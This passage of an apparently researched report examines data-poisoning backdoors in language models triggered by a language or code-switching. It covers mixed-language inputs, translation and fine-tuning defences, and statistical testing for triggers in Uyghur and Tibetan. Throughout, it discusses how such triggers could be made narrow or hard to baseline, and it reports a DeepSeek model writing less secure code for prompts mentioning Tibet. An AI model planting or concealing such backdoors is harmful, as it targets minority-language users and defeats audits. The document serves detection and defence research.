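The thesis also describes an attack by Jin and colleagues (2025), who replaced parts of English texts with Hindi items from a prepared list. The attack succeeded between 88.4 and 95.8 per cent of the time on three English classification tasks, with poisoning rates of up to 15 per cent and as many as 25,000 training examples. Because the Hindi items came from a list, the backdoor may have responded to those particular items more than to language mixing itself.

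Bilingual users might set off these backdoors with ordinary mixed sentences. Lackner expected that a model might not be able to tell natural code-switching from a planted pattern, and added constraints such as a fixed position mainly to make the attack more effective. The clean test sentences contained no switching, so the results don't show how often a natural mixture of English and German would trigger the backdoor.

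#### Filtering and retraining

Both studies tested the ONION filter for out-of-place words and further fine-tuning on clean examples as defenses. The table gives the attack success rates that remained in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

| Defence | Zheng and colleagues, SST-2 | Zheng and colleagues, MLQA | Lackner, SST-2 | Lackner, MLQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 97.4% | 97.6% |
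| ONION | 100% | 97.5% | 83.4% | 55.4% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 100% | 86.0% | 34.0% | 6.0% |

The ONION rows are not directly comparable, because Zheng and colleagues deleted whole sentences and Lackner deleted words. ONION also appeared to succeed on MLQA in the thesis, but F1 fell from 64.7 to 35.5.

Fine-tuning on 4,000 new clean examples was the only defence in the thesis that worked well without harm, and it did so only on MLQA, where F1 rose to 82.9. On SST-2, the retrained model still classified about a third of triggered reviews as positive. Ordinary mistakes probably don't explain all of these, because it classified 91.4 per cent of clean reviews correctly. The set-order trigger survived clean fine-tuning much better, but Zheng and colleagues don't state how many clean examples they used, so the comparison can't show whether paragraph patterns are harder to remove than switched words.

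### A mixed input and a single-language trigger

Mixing languages has a different effect when the trigger is a whole language and the user's text is only partly in that language. Wang and colleagues translated their test questions in full and report no mixed-language test among their main experiments. Each of their training examples was entirely in English or entirely in the trigger language, so training did not teach the model how to respond to mixed text, and most claims about such inputs are predictions.

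**A question in the trigger language with foreign terms.** Suppose a Uyghur question has ten words, two of them Chinese technical terms. It is 80 per cent Uyghur by word count. A tokenizer with few entries for Uyghur might split each Uyghur word into six tokens and each Chinese word into two, so 48 of the 52 tokens, or 92 per cent, would be Uyghur. If the model responds to the overall balance of tokens, the Chinese terms should hardly weaken the trigger. They could weaken it more if the provider's clean data included a lot of Chinese, because Chinese tokens would then make a normal answer more likely.

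If a Chinese question contains one Uyghur name, only a backdoor that depends on particular characters is likely to fire. The code-switching results show that a model can learn to respond to three foreign words, but a model trained on complete German questions might not respond to three German words in an English one.

**An English instruction about a text in the trigger language.** The closest measurement comes from the Vienna thesis, where the whole-review pattern fired on 98.8 to 100 per cent of German reviews under an English instruction. The clean reviews also came with an English instruction, so the models could not use it to tell which answer to give. If a backdoor were trained only on complete German prompts, an English instruction would be new to the model, and the backdoor could fire less often.

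The order of the languages in the input may also matter. If someone pastes a long Uyghur document and then asks in English for a summary, almost all the tokens are Uyghur, but the words closest to the answer are English. Kulumba and colleagues found that the signal of a phrase trigger passed through the last token of the input. If a language trigger works similarly, its effect would depend on how much information about the document's language reaches that token.

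Lackner's MLQA pattern had a switched sentence at the start of the passage and an unswitched question after the passage. It fired in 14 to 44 per cent of cases, even though the models had trained on that arrangement. The clean German examples may have caused much of this weakness, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. If the provider used the same English prompt with clean and poisoned training examples, training would not teach the model to make the payload depend on the prompt, as with the English instruction in the thesis. A customer who adds a long English prompt to a model trained without one changes the balance of languages in every input. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Lackner measured that case.

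**A conversation that changes language.** Chat models usually receive the earlier turns along with each new message, so a German question after ten English exchanges is a mixed input. The effects described here are predictions. If German is the trigger, a backdoor that responds to the latest message would fire, but one that responds to the whole conversation might not. If the payload is an insult, the model might repeat it even after the user returns to English, because the insult is now part of the text the model reads. Three consecutive messages in Chinese, English and German might also complete the set-order trigger, although no single message contains the whole pattern.

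A backdoor that makes a model give wrong answers is especially hard to identify in mixed-language text. Lackner cites work by Zhang and colleagues (2023) in which language models performed significantly worse on code-switched text than on text in one language. A wrong answer to a mixed-language question may therefore be an ordinary failure rather than an effect of the backdoor.

### Translation as a defence

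A defender could translate every question into English before the model reads it, which would remove German as a feature of the input. Wang and colleagues propose this defense against their own attack and describe it as effective because their poisoned models answered English questions nearly as well as clean models did. They report no experiment that measures the payload after translating triggered questions. They then reject the defense as impractical because translation would leave the model's language-specific knowledge unused and can lose meanings particular to a language and its culture.

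The translator is likely to be least accurate in low-resource languages, so the people who most need the protection of input translation would often get the least accurate answers. The system would usually also have to translate the answer back, which could introduce more errors, and an attacker could have poisoned the translator itself.

Zheng and colleagues tested a translation defence called TranslateDefense. It finds texts that contain several languages, picks one of those languages at random and translates the whole text into it. They applied it to the training data before fine-tuning and to the inputs afterwards, using OPUS-MT, an open family of translation models. They report results for Llama 3.

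| Task | Attack success without translation | With translation |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100% | 35.5% |
| Amazon reviews | 100% | 34.5% |
| MLQA | 100% | 33.0% |

The translation defence removed about two thirds of the backdoor's effect. Translation breaks the pattern of languages in the poisoned training examples but leaves their wrong answers in place, so the model still trains on those answers. Zheng and colleagues explain that translated text is worded differently from ordinary text, and that a model could learn this difference as a trigger. If it does, the defence supplies the new trigger when it translates a triggered input with the same kind of system.

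The remaining success rate on SST-2 could have another explanation. Its clean examples were all English, so if the defence translated a poisoned text wholly into Chinese or German, that language would occur only with the payload and act as an ordinary language trigger. If this were the main cause, the remaining success rate should be higher on SST-2 than on the other two tasks, where the clean data included all three languages. The three rates are nearly equal, which favours the explanation based on wording.

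These figures apply to a developer who translates suspicious data before training on it. For a customer who receives a finished model, translating a Chinese–English–German input into one language should remove the trigger almost completely, because the model has learned to associate the payload with the original pattern and not with translated text. The success rate was zero when the researchers disrupted the pattern, but they did not separately report a test of translating inputs to a finished model.

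The two studies also differ in how much translation lowered F1. Zheng and colleagues did not translate single-language texts, and F1 on clean MLQA questions was 65.6 with the defence and 65.5 without it. Lackner translated the entire training and test sets into English or into German. Attack success fell to 13.6 or 14.8 per cent in Gemma and 21.0 or 30.8 per cent in Llama, but F1 dropped from about 65 to about 40 in both models. Many answers in MLQA are short phrases or numbers from the passage, so small changes in wording during translation probably caused much of the drop.

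A defence against a German-language trigger would have to translate every German question, because ordinary ones contain no mixture of languages to single out. This would take more processing than translating only mixed-language text. According to the thesis, translating a training set into one language also removes the linguistic diversity that a multilingual model needs.

Translation can remove a trigger, preserve it or create a new one, depending on what the backdoor responds to and when the translation happens.

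| Situation | Effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A program translates a German question into English for a finished model with a German trigger | Removes the trigger | Prediction from the model's normal answers in English |
| A program translates a mixed text into one language for a finished model with a set-order trigger | Removes the trigger | Prediction from the zero rates for disrupted patterns |
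| A user translates a Spanish trigger remark into another language | Often preserves it | He and colleagues measured this in GPT-4o and, for some languages, in BLOOM |
| A program translates a Uyghur question into Chinese for a model that reacts to anything except English | Preserves the trigger | Prediction |
| A developer translates poisoned training texts and keeps their wrong answers | May create a trigger based on wording | Zheng and colleagues found success rates of 33 to 35.5 per cent |
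| An English speaker's question passes through a translator into German | Supplies the trigger | Follows from the definition of a language trigger |

The last case could arise without the user's knowledge, for example when a service translates customers' messages into its local staff's language before a model drafts replies. A translator may also leave names, quotations or technical terms in the original language, so a backdoor triggered by a script's characters could still fire after translation into English.

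### How many of the intended victims a trigger reaches

The number of people a language trigger reaches depends on its success rate and on how those people write. Suppose an attacker wants to reach 1,000 speakers of one minority language in China, each of whom asks one question. These numbers are invented.

| How they write to the model | Users | Payload appears for | Users reached |
|---|---|---|---|
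| In the trigger language | 400 | 90% | 360 |
| In a mixture of languages | 150 | 50% | 75 |
| In Chinese, or through a translator into English | 450 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 435 |

The reach is the sum, over the groups, of each group's share of users multiplied by its firing rate:

reach = 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.435

A tester who tried only complete questions in the trigger language would measure a 90 per cent success rate, but the backdoor reaches 43.5 per cent of the intended victims. If the trigger always worked for people who write entirely in their own language, the backdoor would reach 40 more users. If 100 people switched from Chinese or a translator to writing in their own language, it would reach 90 more, so users' habits can matter more than how reliably the trigger works.

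Repeated use raises the total, but only to a limit. If each user asked five questions, each with the same independent chance of firing the backdoor, it would fire for practically all of the 400 and about 145 of the 150 who mix languages, or 545 people. The other 450 would still never see it. The assumption of independence also makes 545 a high estimate, because a trigger that works on only some types of question, like the narrow ones in *BadLingual*, might never fire for someone who always asked other types.

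The 450 people are safe only if the trigger is specific to the minority language. Suppose 250 of them write in Chinese and the model has learned to respond to anything that is not English. If the payload also appeared for 90 per cent of these 250, the reach would rise by 225, from 435 to 660, but the backdoor would also affect Chinese-speaking users everywhere else. Higher reach within the target group can therefore indicate an imprecise trigger.

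Even a trigger confined to one language would affect people whom the attacker did not intend to harm:

- learners of the language, and scholars who study it
- translators, interpreters and journalists who paste in documents
- aid workers, lawyers and officials who deal with its speakers
- people who use a translator to write to a friend or customer in that language
- testers, and companies whose software processes text in many languages

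A less specific trigger would also fire for speakers of related languages, people who write in the same script, and people who include a foreign name or quotation in their question.

The people a backdoor hits outside its target group can outnumber the intended victims. Suppose the same service has another 100,000 users outside the target group, and 500 of them submit text in the trigger language, mostly documents under an English instruction. If the payload appears for half of them, the backdoor reaches 250 unintended people. If it also fires by accident for 0.5 per cent of the remaining 99,500, that adds about 498 more. The attacker would have hit 748 people outside the target group and 435 inside it. A test with 200 ordinary inputs would probably miss a false firing rate of 0.5 per cent, since it has about a 37 per cent chance of showing no cases, and a single case would look like a mistake.

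Differences in how people write also make the backdoor harder for its victims to recognize. Two members of the same community could ask the same question, one in their own language and one through a translation tool, and only the first would receive the insult. Someone who writes in the trigger language and translates only the model's answer would still trigger the backdoor, but could easily blame the translation tool for the offensive sentence. Reports that seem contradictory may therefore come from the same backdoor.

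## Testing for a language trigger, and why Uyghur and Tibetan are hard to baseline

A secret trigger phrase can be any string of words, so testers can't find it by trying every possibility. A language trigger looks much easier to find because people use chatbots in few enough languages for a tester to try them all. Even if no tester does, someone using the model in the trigger language would soon notice the payload and complain.

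The argument works for some backdoors, including the insult that Wang and colleagues planted, but it depends on the unstated assumption that whoever sees the payload can tell it apart from the model's ordinary behaviour.

### Trying every language

The fastText classifier covers 176 languages. Sending 200 prompts in each would take 35,200 prompts, which is feasible. CrowdStrike sent 30,250 prompts to each model it tested for *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025).

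Detecting a strong trigger with an obvious payload takes far fewer prompts. If the payload appears on a share p of prompts in the trigger language, the chance that none of n prompts produces it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 90 per cent, that chance is 1 per cent for two prompts.

This plan can miss a trigger that combines a language with something else. The German backdoor that Wang and colleagues planted using one kind of question fired on only 4.6 per cent of questions about physical common sense, so a test with twenty of those would have a 39 per cent chance of missing it. That backdoor was narrow by accident, but a provider could make one narrow on purpose, for example by planting a payload that appears only when someone asks about passports in Uyghur. A topic alone can also work as a trigger, as He and colleagues found.

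Testing 50 topics in 176 languages, with 200 prompts for each topic in each language, takes 1.76 million prompts. A large laboratory could send that many, but it would also need good prompts in every language and a reliable way to judge the answers.

Testing many languages also produces false alarms. If a tester compares a harmless model with a baseline in 176 languages at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about nine languages should look suspicious by chance. A threshold strict enough to prevent this (5 per cent divided by 176) requires about two and a half times as many prompts per language.

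### Relying on speakers to notice

Speakers of a language would recognize an insult at once, but a subtle payload is harder to notice. A user who asks a question usually doesn't know the answer, so they may not recognize a wrong one. If the payload raised the share of wrong answers from 20 to 25 per cent, someone who asks ten questions a week would get 2.5 wrong answers on average instead of two, and would need many months of careful records to notice the change.

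Speakers also rarely see what the model tells other people, so to discover that its answers are worse in their language, they would have to ask the same questions in another language and compare. People who use a language that chatbots handle badly already expect mistakes, so they have less reason to look for a cause.

Complaints may not reach anyone who would investigate. If the provider is the attacker and runs the model as an online service, users' complaints go to the attacker. If other companies download and run the model, each may receive only a few complaints and attribute them to the model's poor support for the language.

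### What a baseline requires

To establish a baseline, a tester needs a trustworthy reference model that knows the language about as well as the suspect model does, prompts with known correct answers, and people or software able to judge the replies in that language.

The number of prompts depends on how often the payload would appear anyway. For a standard comparison of two groups of the same size, the number needed in each is approximately

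n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the rate in the reference model and p₂ is the rate in the suspect model. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of p₂ − p₁. The table gives the results for a rise of 5 percentage points.

| Rate in the reference model | Rate in the suspect model | Prompts needed in each group |
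|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | about 210 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 20% | 25% | about 1,100 |
| 50% | 55% | about 1,560 |

An unpoisoned model hardly ever produces a fixed insult, so the first row applies to that payload. The lower rows apply to wrong answers, which an unpoisoned model also gives, particularly in a language it knows badly. A test of 100 questions could reliably detect a rise from a baseline of 20 per cent only if the new rate were about 38 per cent or more.

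These figures assume independent prompts. Asking one question five times gives less information than asking five different questions, because a model that fails on a question once is likely to fail on it again.

### How well models handle Uyghur and Tibetan

The most recent broad test is CMiLBench, which Li, Cao and colleagues built for Tibetan, Uyghur and Mongolian and describe in *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (2026). It has 24,663 items in 17 tasks, and they ran 14 models on it. One task has 1,500 multiple-choice questions per language on general subjects, translated from a Chinese test. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent.

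| Model | Tibetan | Uyghur |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81.9% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | 43.3% | 71.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 31.7% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 26.5% | 30.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 27.6% | 31.0% |
| GLM-4 (9B) | 16.1% | 21.7% |

The last three rows are chat versions of models that Wang and colleagues poisoned. Suppose an attacker gave the small Llama model a backdoor that always picks option A in Tibetan. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four options, the model would score 25 per cent, compared with 26.5 per cent without the backdoor. Detecting that difference from accuracy alone would take about 14,000 questions per group. Counting how often the model picks A would be much quicker, but wouldn't help against a payload that picks wrong options in no fixed pattern.

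The problem is smaller for the strongest models. Gemini's scores are high enough for a drop to show, and a tester could detect a 5-point fall with about 1,000 questions in each group. All the commercial models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The problem is greatest for small open models, which are also the easiest for an outsider to poison and republish.

Models also do poorly on other benchmarks. For *TLUE* (2025), a Tibetan benchmark, experts translated a knowledge test and a safety test by hand, and most of the models tested scored below random guessing. Such a score often means a model isn't answering in the required format, so it reflects more than knowledge. *MiLiC-Eval* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) covers Tibetan, Uyghur, Kazakh and Mongolian with about 24,000 items in nine tasks. Open models did badly on grammar-dependent tasks and on languages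 with several scripts.

Models without any known backdoor can also behave very differently from one minority language to another. On CMiLBench's multiple-choice safety questions, GLM-4 averaged 41.8 per cent in Mongolian, 21.1 in Tibetan and 9.8 in Uyghur, and it got none of the Uyghur questions on the safety of services right. Li, Cao and colleagues don't explain these scores. GLM-4 more likely failed to name an option in the expected form than responded to a trigger, but a tester who saw only the scores could easily suspect a Uyghur trigger.

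CMiLBench would be an imperfect test for a language trigger even if every model did well on it. Its instructions are in Chinese, and only the material is in the minority language. Li, Cao and colleagues justify this by how people in China use the languages and how well models follow Chinese instructions. A backdoor trained on prompts written wholly in Uyghur might fire less often on these mixed prompts, so a clean result wouldn't rule it out.

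### Tokenizers and the Mongolian and Thai results

The models are weak partly because of how their tokenizers split the text. In *MC²*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2023) collected a large corpus of the same four languages and examined the vocabulary of XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model. The vocabulary had 3 tokens for Tibetan and 5 for Mongolian, but more than 14,000 for the Arabic script. They added 3,000 tokens for each language before training this model and a version of Llama 2 on their corpus.

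Uyghur text can use some of the Arabic-script tokens, although many of them are pieces of Arabic words. A tokenizer that falls back on bytes may use two tokens for an Arabic-script letter and three for a Tibetan one. In the worst case, 60 Tibetan letters become 180 tokens, while an English sentence of that length needs about 15. The model has to assemble words from tiny fragments, which raises its baseline error rate.

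The same fragments may make Tibetan easy to use as a trigger. Every Tibetan letter starts with the same byte, followed by one of only four possible second bytes. A model could therefore learn to recognize Tibetan without understanding it, and it would not need to write Tibetan if the payload were a fixed sentence in English or Chinese. A provider could plant such a backdoor in a model too weak in Tibetan for anyone to test properly. Dzongkha is written in the same script, so a model that relied on these bytes would produce the payload for Dzongkha speakers too.

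Thai has a similarly regular byte pattern, yet Thai and Mongolian were the two weak triggers in Wang and colleagues' twelve-language experiment, where the backdoor was meant to make Llama-3.1-8B answer with option A. Wang and colleagues suggest that the tokenizer produced too many "unknown" tokens, but this doesn't fit a tokenizer that falls back on bytes. They could have checked in minutes by encoding their translated questions and decoding them again. Zhang and colleagues note that BLOOM and two other multilingual models can also encode languages they never saw in training.

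A weaker version of the explanation could still be true, because byte fragments are harder to learn from than whole words. But Finnish, Dutch and Vietnamese worked better as triggers than Thai, even though Meta officially supports Thai in Llama 3.1 and not the other three. The Mongolian questions were probably in Cyrillic, the script mBART uses for Mongolian, and the model has many Cyrillic tokens because of Russian, which was also a strong trigger. *MM-Eval* (2024) explains that people in China's Inner Mongolia use the traditional script instead. CMiLBench uses that script too, so its very low Mongolian scores are weak evidence of how well Llama could read these questions.

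Poor translations could have weakened both triggers, and so could chance, since Wang and colleagues show one result per language in a chart and give no figure for either trigger in the text. Counting the tokens per question and asking native speakers to rate a sample of the translations would help separate these causes.

None of the experiments described in earlier sections, including those by Wang and colleagues, involved planting a backdoor in Uyghur or Tibetan, though a less well-known study may exist. One practical obstacle is that the 50-language version of mBART, which Wang and colleagues cite, covers Mongolian and Thai but neither Uyghur nor Tibetan. Their success with Arabic suggests that Uyghur's script would be no obstacle, but it doesn't show how the attack would work in a language the model has hardly been trained on.

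### Scripts, labels and sources

Testing Uyghur in each of its three scripts can help show whether a trigger responds to the language or the script, but each script needs its own baseline. CMiLBench includes Uyghur only in Arabic script. A model's error rate on that text does not reliably predict its error rate on Latin-script Uyghur, which has different tokens and less training text.

A change of script can also change a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of XLM-RoBERTa on Kazakh, one on 900 MB of text in the Arabic script used in China and the other on 900 MB in the Cyrillic script used in Kazakhstan. They gave both copies 25 sentences to complete, each with one ending that fits China and one that fits Kazakhstan. For a sentence about the currency used "here", the Arabic-script model chose the renminbi and the Cyrillic model chose the tenge. Overall, the Arabic-script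 model chose the ending for China 84 per cent of the time, and the Cyrillic model chose the ending for Kazakhstan 56 per cent of the time.

The second figure, 14 out of 25, is barely above chance, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. Still, the Arabic-script result suggests that a model can pick up one community's point of view from the text available in that community's script. A tester who found that a model gave different political answers in Uyghur and English might mistake the effect of ordinary Uyghur web content for a planted bias.

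To find out what a model was trained on, testers have to rely on the language labels in its training data. Zhang and colleagues checked the 654 websites behind the Uyghur part of CulturaX, a large public data set, and found that 16 per cent of the data was actually in Kazakh or Arabic, which use similar scripts. In OSCAR, another public collection, the share was 33 per cent. The introduction to their paper gives 34 per cent for CulturaX, but the sizes they report before and after cleaning support the lower figure. Kreutzer and colleagues found similar mislabelling in many other languages.

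When data is mislabelled, a developer who searches the Uyghur data for poisoned examples will spend time on Kazakh pages and may never look at Uyghur pages filed under another language. A reference model supposedly trained only on Uyghur may also have been trained on some Kazakh, which spoils any comparison between the two languages. A language classifier can make the same mistakes when the tester uses it to check which language the model answered in.

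Cleaner data can still differ from what users write. Zhang and colleagues drew their corpus mainly from hand-picked websites. Most of it is news, with smaller amounts of cultural, government and encyclopedia text, and they warn that it may carry the biases of the media outlets. Prompts taken from such a source resemble news articles, whereas users ask about homework, recipes and illnesses in everyday language. News-style prompts would miss a backdoor that responded only to informal questions.

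Translated prompts cover more subjects but may not read like something a speaker would write. They make up 57 per cent of CMiLBench, where experts corrected them line by line. Li, Cao and colleagues found that models scored 11.4 to 13.9 points lower on knowledge questions drawn from the communities' own materials than on translated ones. If a tester measured the baseline on translated questions and the suspect model on questions from Tibetan or Uyghur sources, a model with no backdoor could appear to have lost more than 10 points.

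### Chinese answers and scarce raters

A model may understand a Uyghur question and reply in Chinese. The poisoned chat versions of Qwen often did this when Wang and colleagues queried them in other languages. A tester then has to decide how to count the reply. If the payload is a Uyghur sentence, a tester who searches for that exact sentence will miss a Chinese version of it. Llama 3 caused a similar problem for He and colleagues because it tended to translate an English payload into the user's language.

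A backdoor's payload could also be a change in the output language. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. A provider could make a model answer Uyghur speakers in Chinese, and from outside this would look the same as the effect of weak training in Uyghur. Only a reference model with similar training could show that the switch happens more often than weak training would explain.

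Judging open-ended answers requires people who read the language well. Li, Cao and colleagues recruited nine experts for CMiLBench, two linguists and a computer scientist for each of its three languages. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored the open-ended answers, and the researchers compared automatic and human scores on 450 of them. The correlation was 0.77 for Tibetan and 0.78 for Uyghur. More than 84 per cent of all the automatic scores were within one point of the human score on a 0-to-5 scale.

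This is good enough for ranking models, as the researchers do. It is less suitable for detecting a slight slant, since nearly one in six scores differed from the human score by more than a point. The two judges were also among the 14 models being ranked. In a backdoor test, the judge also has to read Uyghur, so it needs its own baseline, and a judge that shared the suspect model's backdoor could score the payload as acceptable.

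### A comparison of differences

One way to get round the lack of a direct baseline is to compare differences. The tester puts the same questions to the suspect model and a reference model, in Uyghur and in a related language such as Kazakh. If S stands for the suspect's error rate, R for the reference model's, and the subscripts for the languages, the quantity of interest is

D = (S_Uyghur − S_Kazakh) − (R_Uyghur − R_Kazakh)

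The first bracket corrects for a suspect model that is bad at Turkic languages in general, and the second corrects for Uyghur questions that are harder than Kazakh ones for any model. With the invented error rates below, D is (45 − 30) − (33 − 28), or 10 percentage points.

| | Uyghur | Kazakh | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 45% | 30% | 15 points |
| Reference model | 33% | 28% | 5 points |

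Kazakh is a useful comparison for Uyghur because speakers in China write it in Arabic letters, like Uyghur, and those in Kazakhstan write it in Cyrillic. According to Zhang and colleagues, fixed rules can convert Kazakh perfectly from one script to the other, so a tester can also measure the effect of script alone. Uyghur in Latin letters can be compared with Uzbek in Latin letters. Dzongkha is the natural comparison for Tibetan because they share a script. *MiLiC-Eval* is the best existing material for such a test because it has parallel tasks in its four languages, including Uyghur and Kazakh. None of these benchmarks includes Dzongkha, so the tester would need Dzongkha speakers to write or check the questions.

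Measuring D requires a larger test than a simple comparison of two models, because each of the four error rates has its own sampling error. With error rates near 20 per cent, detecting a D of 5 points takes about 2,100 questions in each of the four groups, or 8,400 answers in all, while the simple comparison takes about 2,200. Using the same questions in all four groups would reduce the total somewhat.

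Asking more questions won't help if the backdoor responds to anything that isn't English, or to any text in Arabic letters, because it then raises the Kazakh error rate as well and D shrinks towards zero. The tester would then miss a backdoor that affects more people than one with a narrower trigger. Comparing the suspect and reference models separately in each language would reveal the backdoor, but that again requires the two models to be equally good at the language.

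The related language may also be a poor match. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa to sort Chinese texts into ten topics, then tested it on four other languages. It was right 86.3 per cent of the time in Uyghur and 35.8 per cent in Arabic-script Kazakh. Uyghur was the only one of the four in the model's original training data. The Uyghur test may also have been easier, because mBERT, which was not trained on Uyghur, still scored 67.7 per cent. The two languages are closely related and share a script, but their scores were very different without any backdoor.

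Kazakh in Cyrillic has a different drawback, as it may be much easier than Uyghur for many models. *When Being Unseen from mBERT is just the Beginning* (2020) reports that mBERT did worse on Uyghur than a simple model that ignores context. The proposed reason is that mBERT had learned other Turkic languages, such as Turkish and Kazakh, in Latin or Cyrillic letters.

If the reference model and the suspect learned from the same poisoned data, both could contain the same backdoor, and its effect would cancel out in D. A clean reference model can also differ from the suspect for ordinary reasons, and the CMiLBench scores give an idea of how much. For each of the 14 models, the table shows how far its Uyghur scores were above or below its Tibetan scores. The basic tasks include reading, reasoning and general knowledge.

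| Uyghur score minus Tibetan score | Basic tasks | Safety questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 14 models | +2.7 points | +6.1 points |
| Lowest | −3.5 (Gemini 3 Flash) | −35.4 (Qwen 2.5, 32B) |
| Highest | +7.9 (Qwen 2.5, 7B) | +38.1 (Mistral, 7B) |
| Standard deviation | 3.5 | 20.3 |

If these gaps roughly follow a bell curve, a fifteenth model's gap would have to be about 8 points from the average on the basic tasks, or about 45 points on the safety questions, before a tester could call it unusual with 95 per cent confidence. The two sizes of Qwen 2.5 differ by 67 points on safety. A tester could not distinguish a backdoor that made a model 5 points worse in Uyghur from this variation, however many questions they asked.

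Uyghur is related to Kazakh but not to Tibetan, so the gaps between Uyghur and Kazakh might vary less across models. A tester would have to measure them in several reference models to find out. The best reference would be a version of the suspect model from before the fine-tuning in question, since the two would share most of their training. This works only if the earlier version has no backdoor, and a dishonest provider wouldn't release it.

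### An English test with a usable baseline

CrowdStrike avoided most of these obstacles in its test of DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because it wrote its prompts in English. It set 50 programming tasks and began each with a standing instruction to be a helpful assistant that generates code. It then added irrelevant details, such as that the client was a bank, was based in Tibet or was run by Uyghurs. The 50 tasks, with 121 versions of the instruction and five repeats, made 30,250 prompts per model. Another AI model graded the code for security flaws. On 85 answers that a person had also graded, it identified vulnerable code correctly 91 per cent of the time.

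DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19 per cent of its answers when the prompt had no added details, and in 27.2 per cent when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 per cent, though the relative increase is 43 per cent.

The model answered each version of the instruction 250 times. If the 19 per cent also comes from 250 answers, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. With 120 versions to compare with the baseline, several such differences should appear even if the details have no effect. Answers to the same task also resemble each other, which makes chance differences more likely. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement each made code significantly less secure, but it doesn't give the pooled rates or name the statistical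 test. A rate pooled across every version that mentions Tibet would be much more reliable than the single figure of 27.2 per cent.

The finding is still easier to check than any result in Uyghur would be. The tester changes a few words, keeps the task, language and judge the same, and uses the model's answers without those words as the baseline. The judge's mistakes also matter less, because random errors affect both groups and tend to shrink the difference between them. Its mistakes could create a difference only if the judge itself reacted to the mention of Tibet.

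CrowdStrike did not find a language trigger, and it doubts that anyone planted the effect. It suggests that training the model to follow official Chinese positions may have led it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative traits, and that these associations then affected unrelated behaviour. The company says it does not have enough information to determine the cause.

The study also exposes a confound that would affect tests in Uyghur or Tibetan. People who write in Tibetan are more likely than others to mention Tibet, so a model that reacts to the topic could appear to react to the language. A tester could separate the two by asking about Tibet and about a neutral subject, such as arithmetic, in both Tibetan and English. A topic effect should appear only for questions about Tibet, in both languages. A language trigger should appear for both subjects in Tibetan, and a backdoor that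 needs both conditions should appear only for questions about Tibet in Tibetan.
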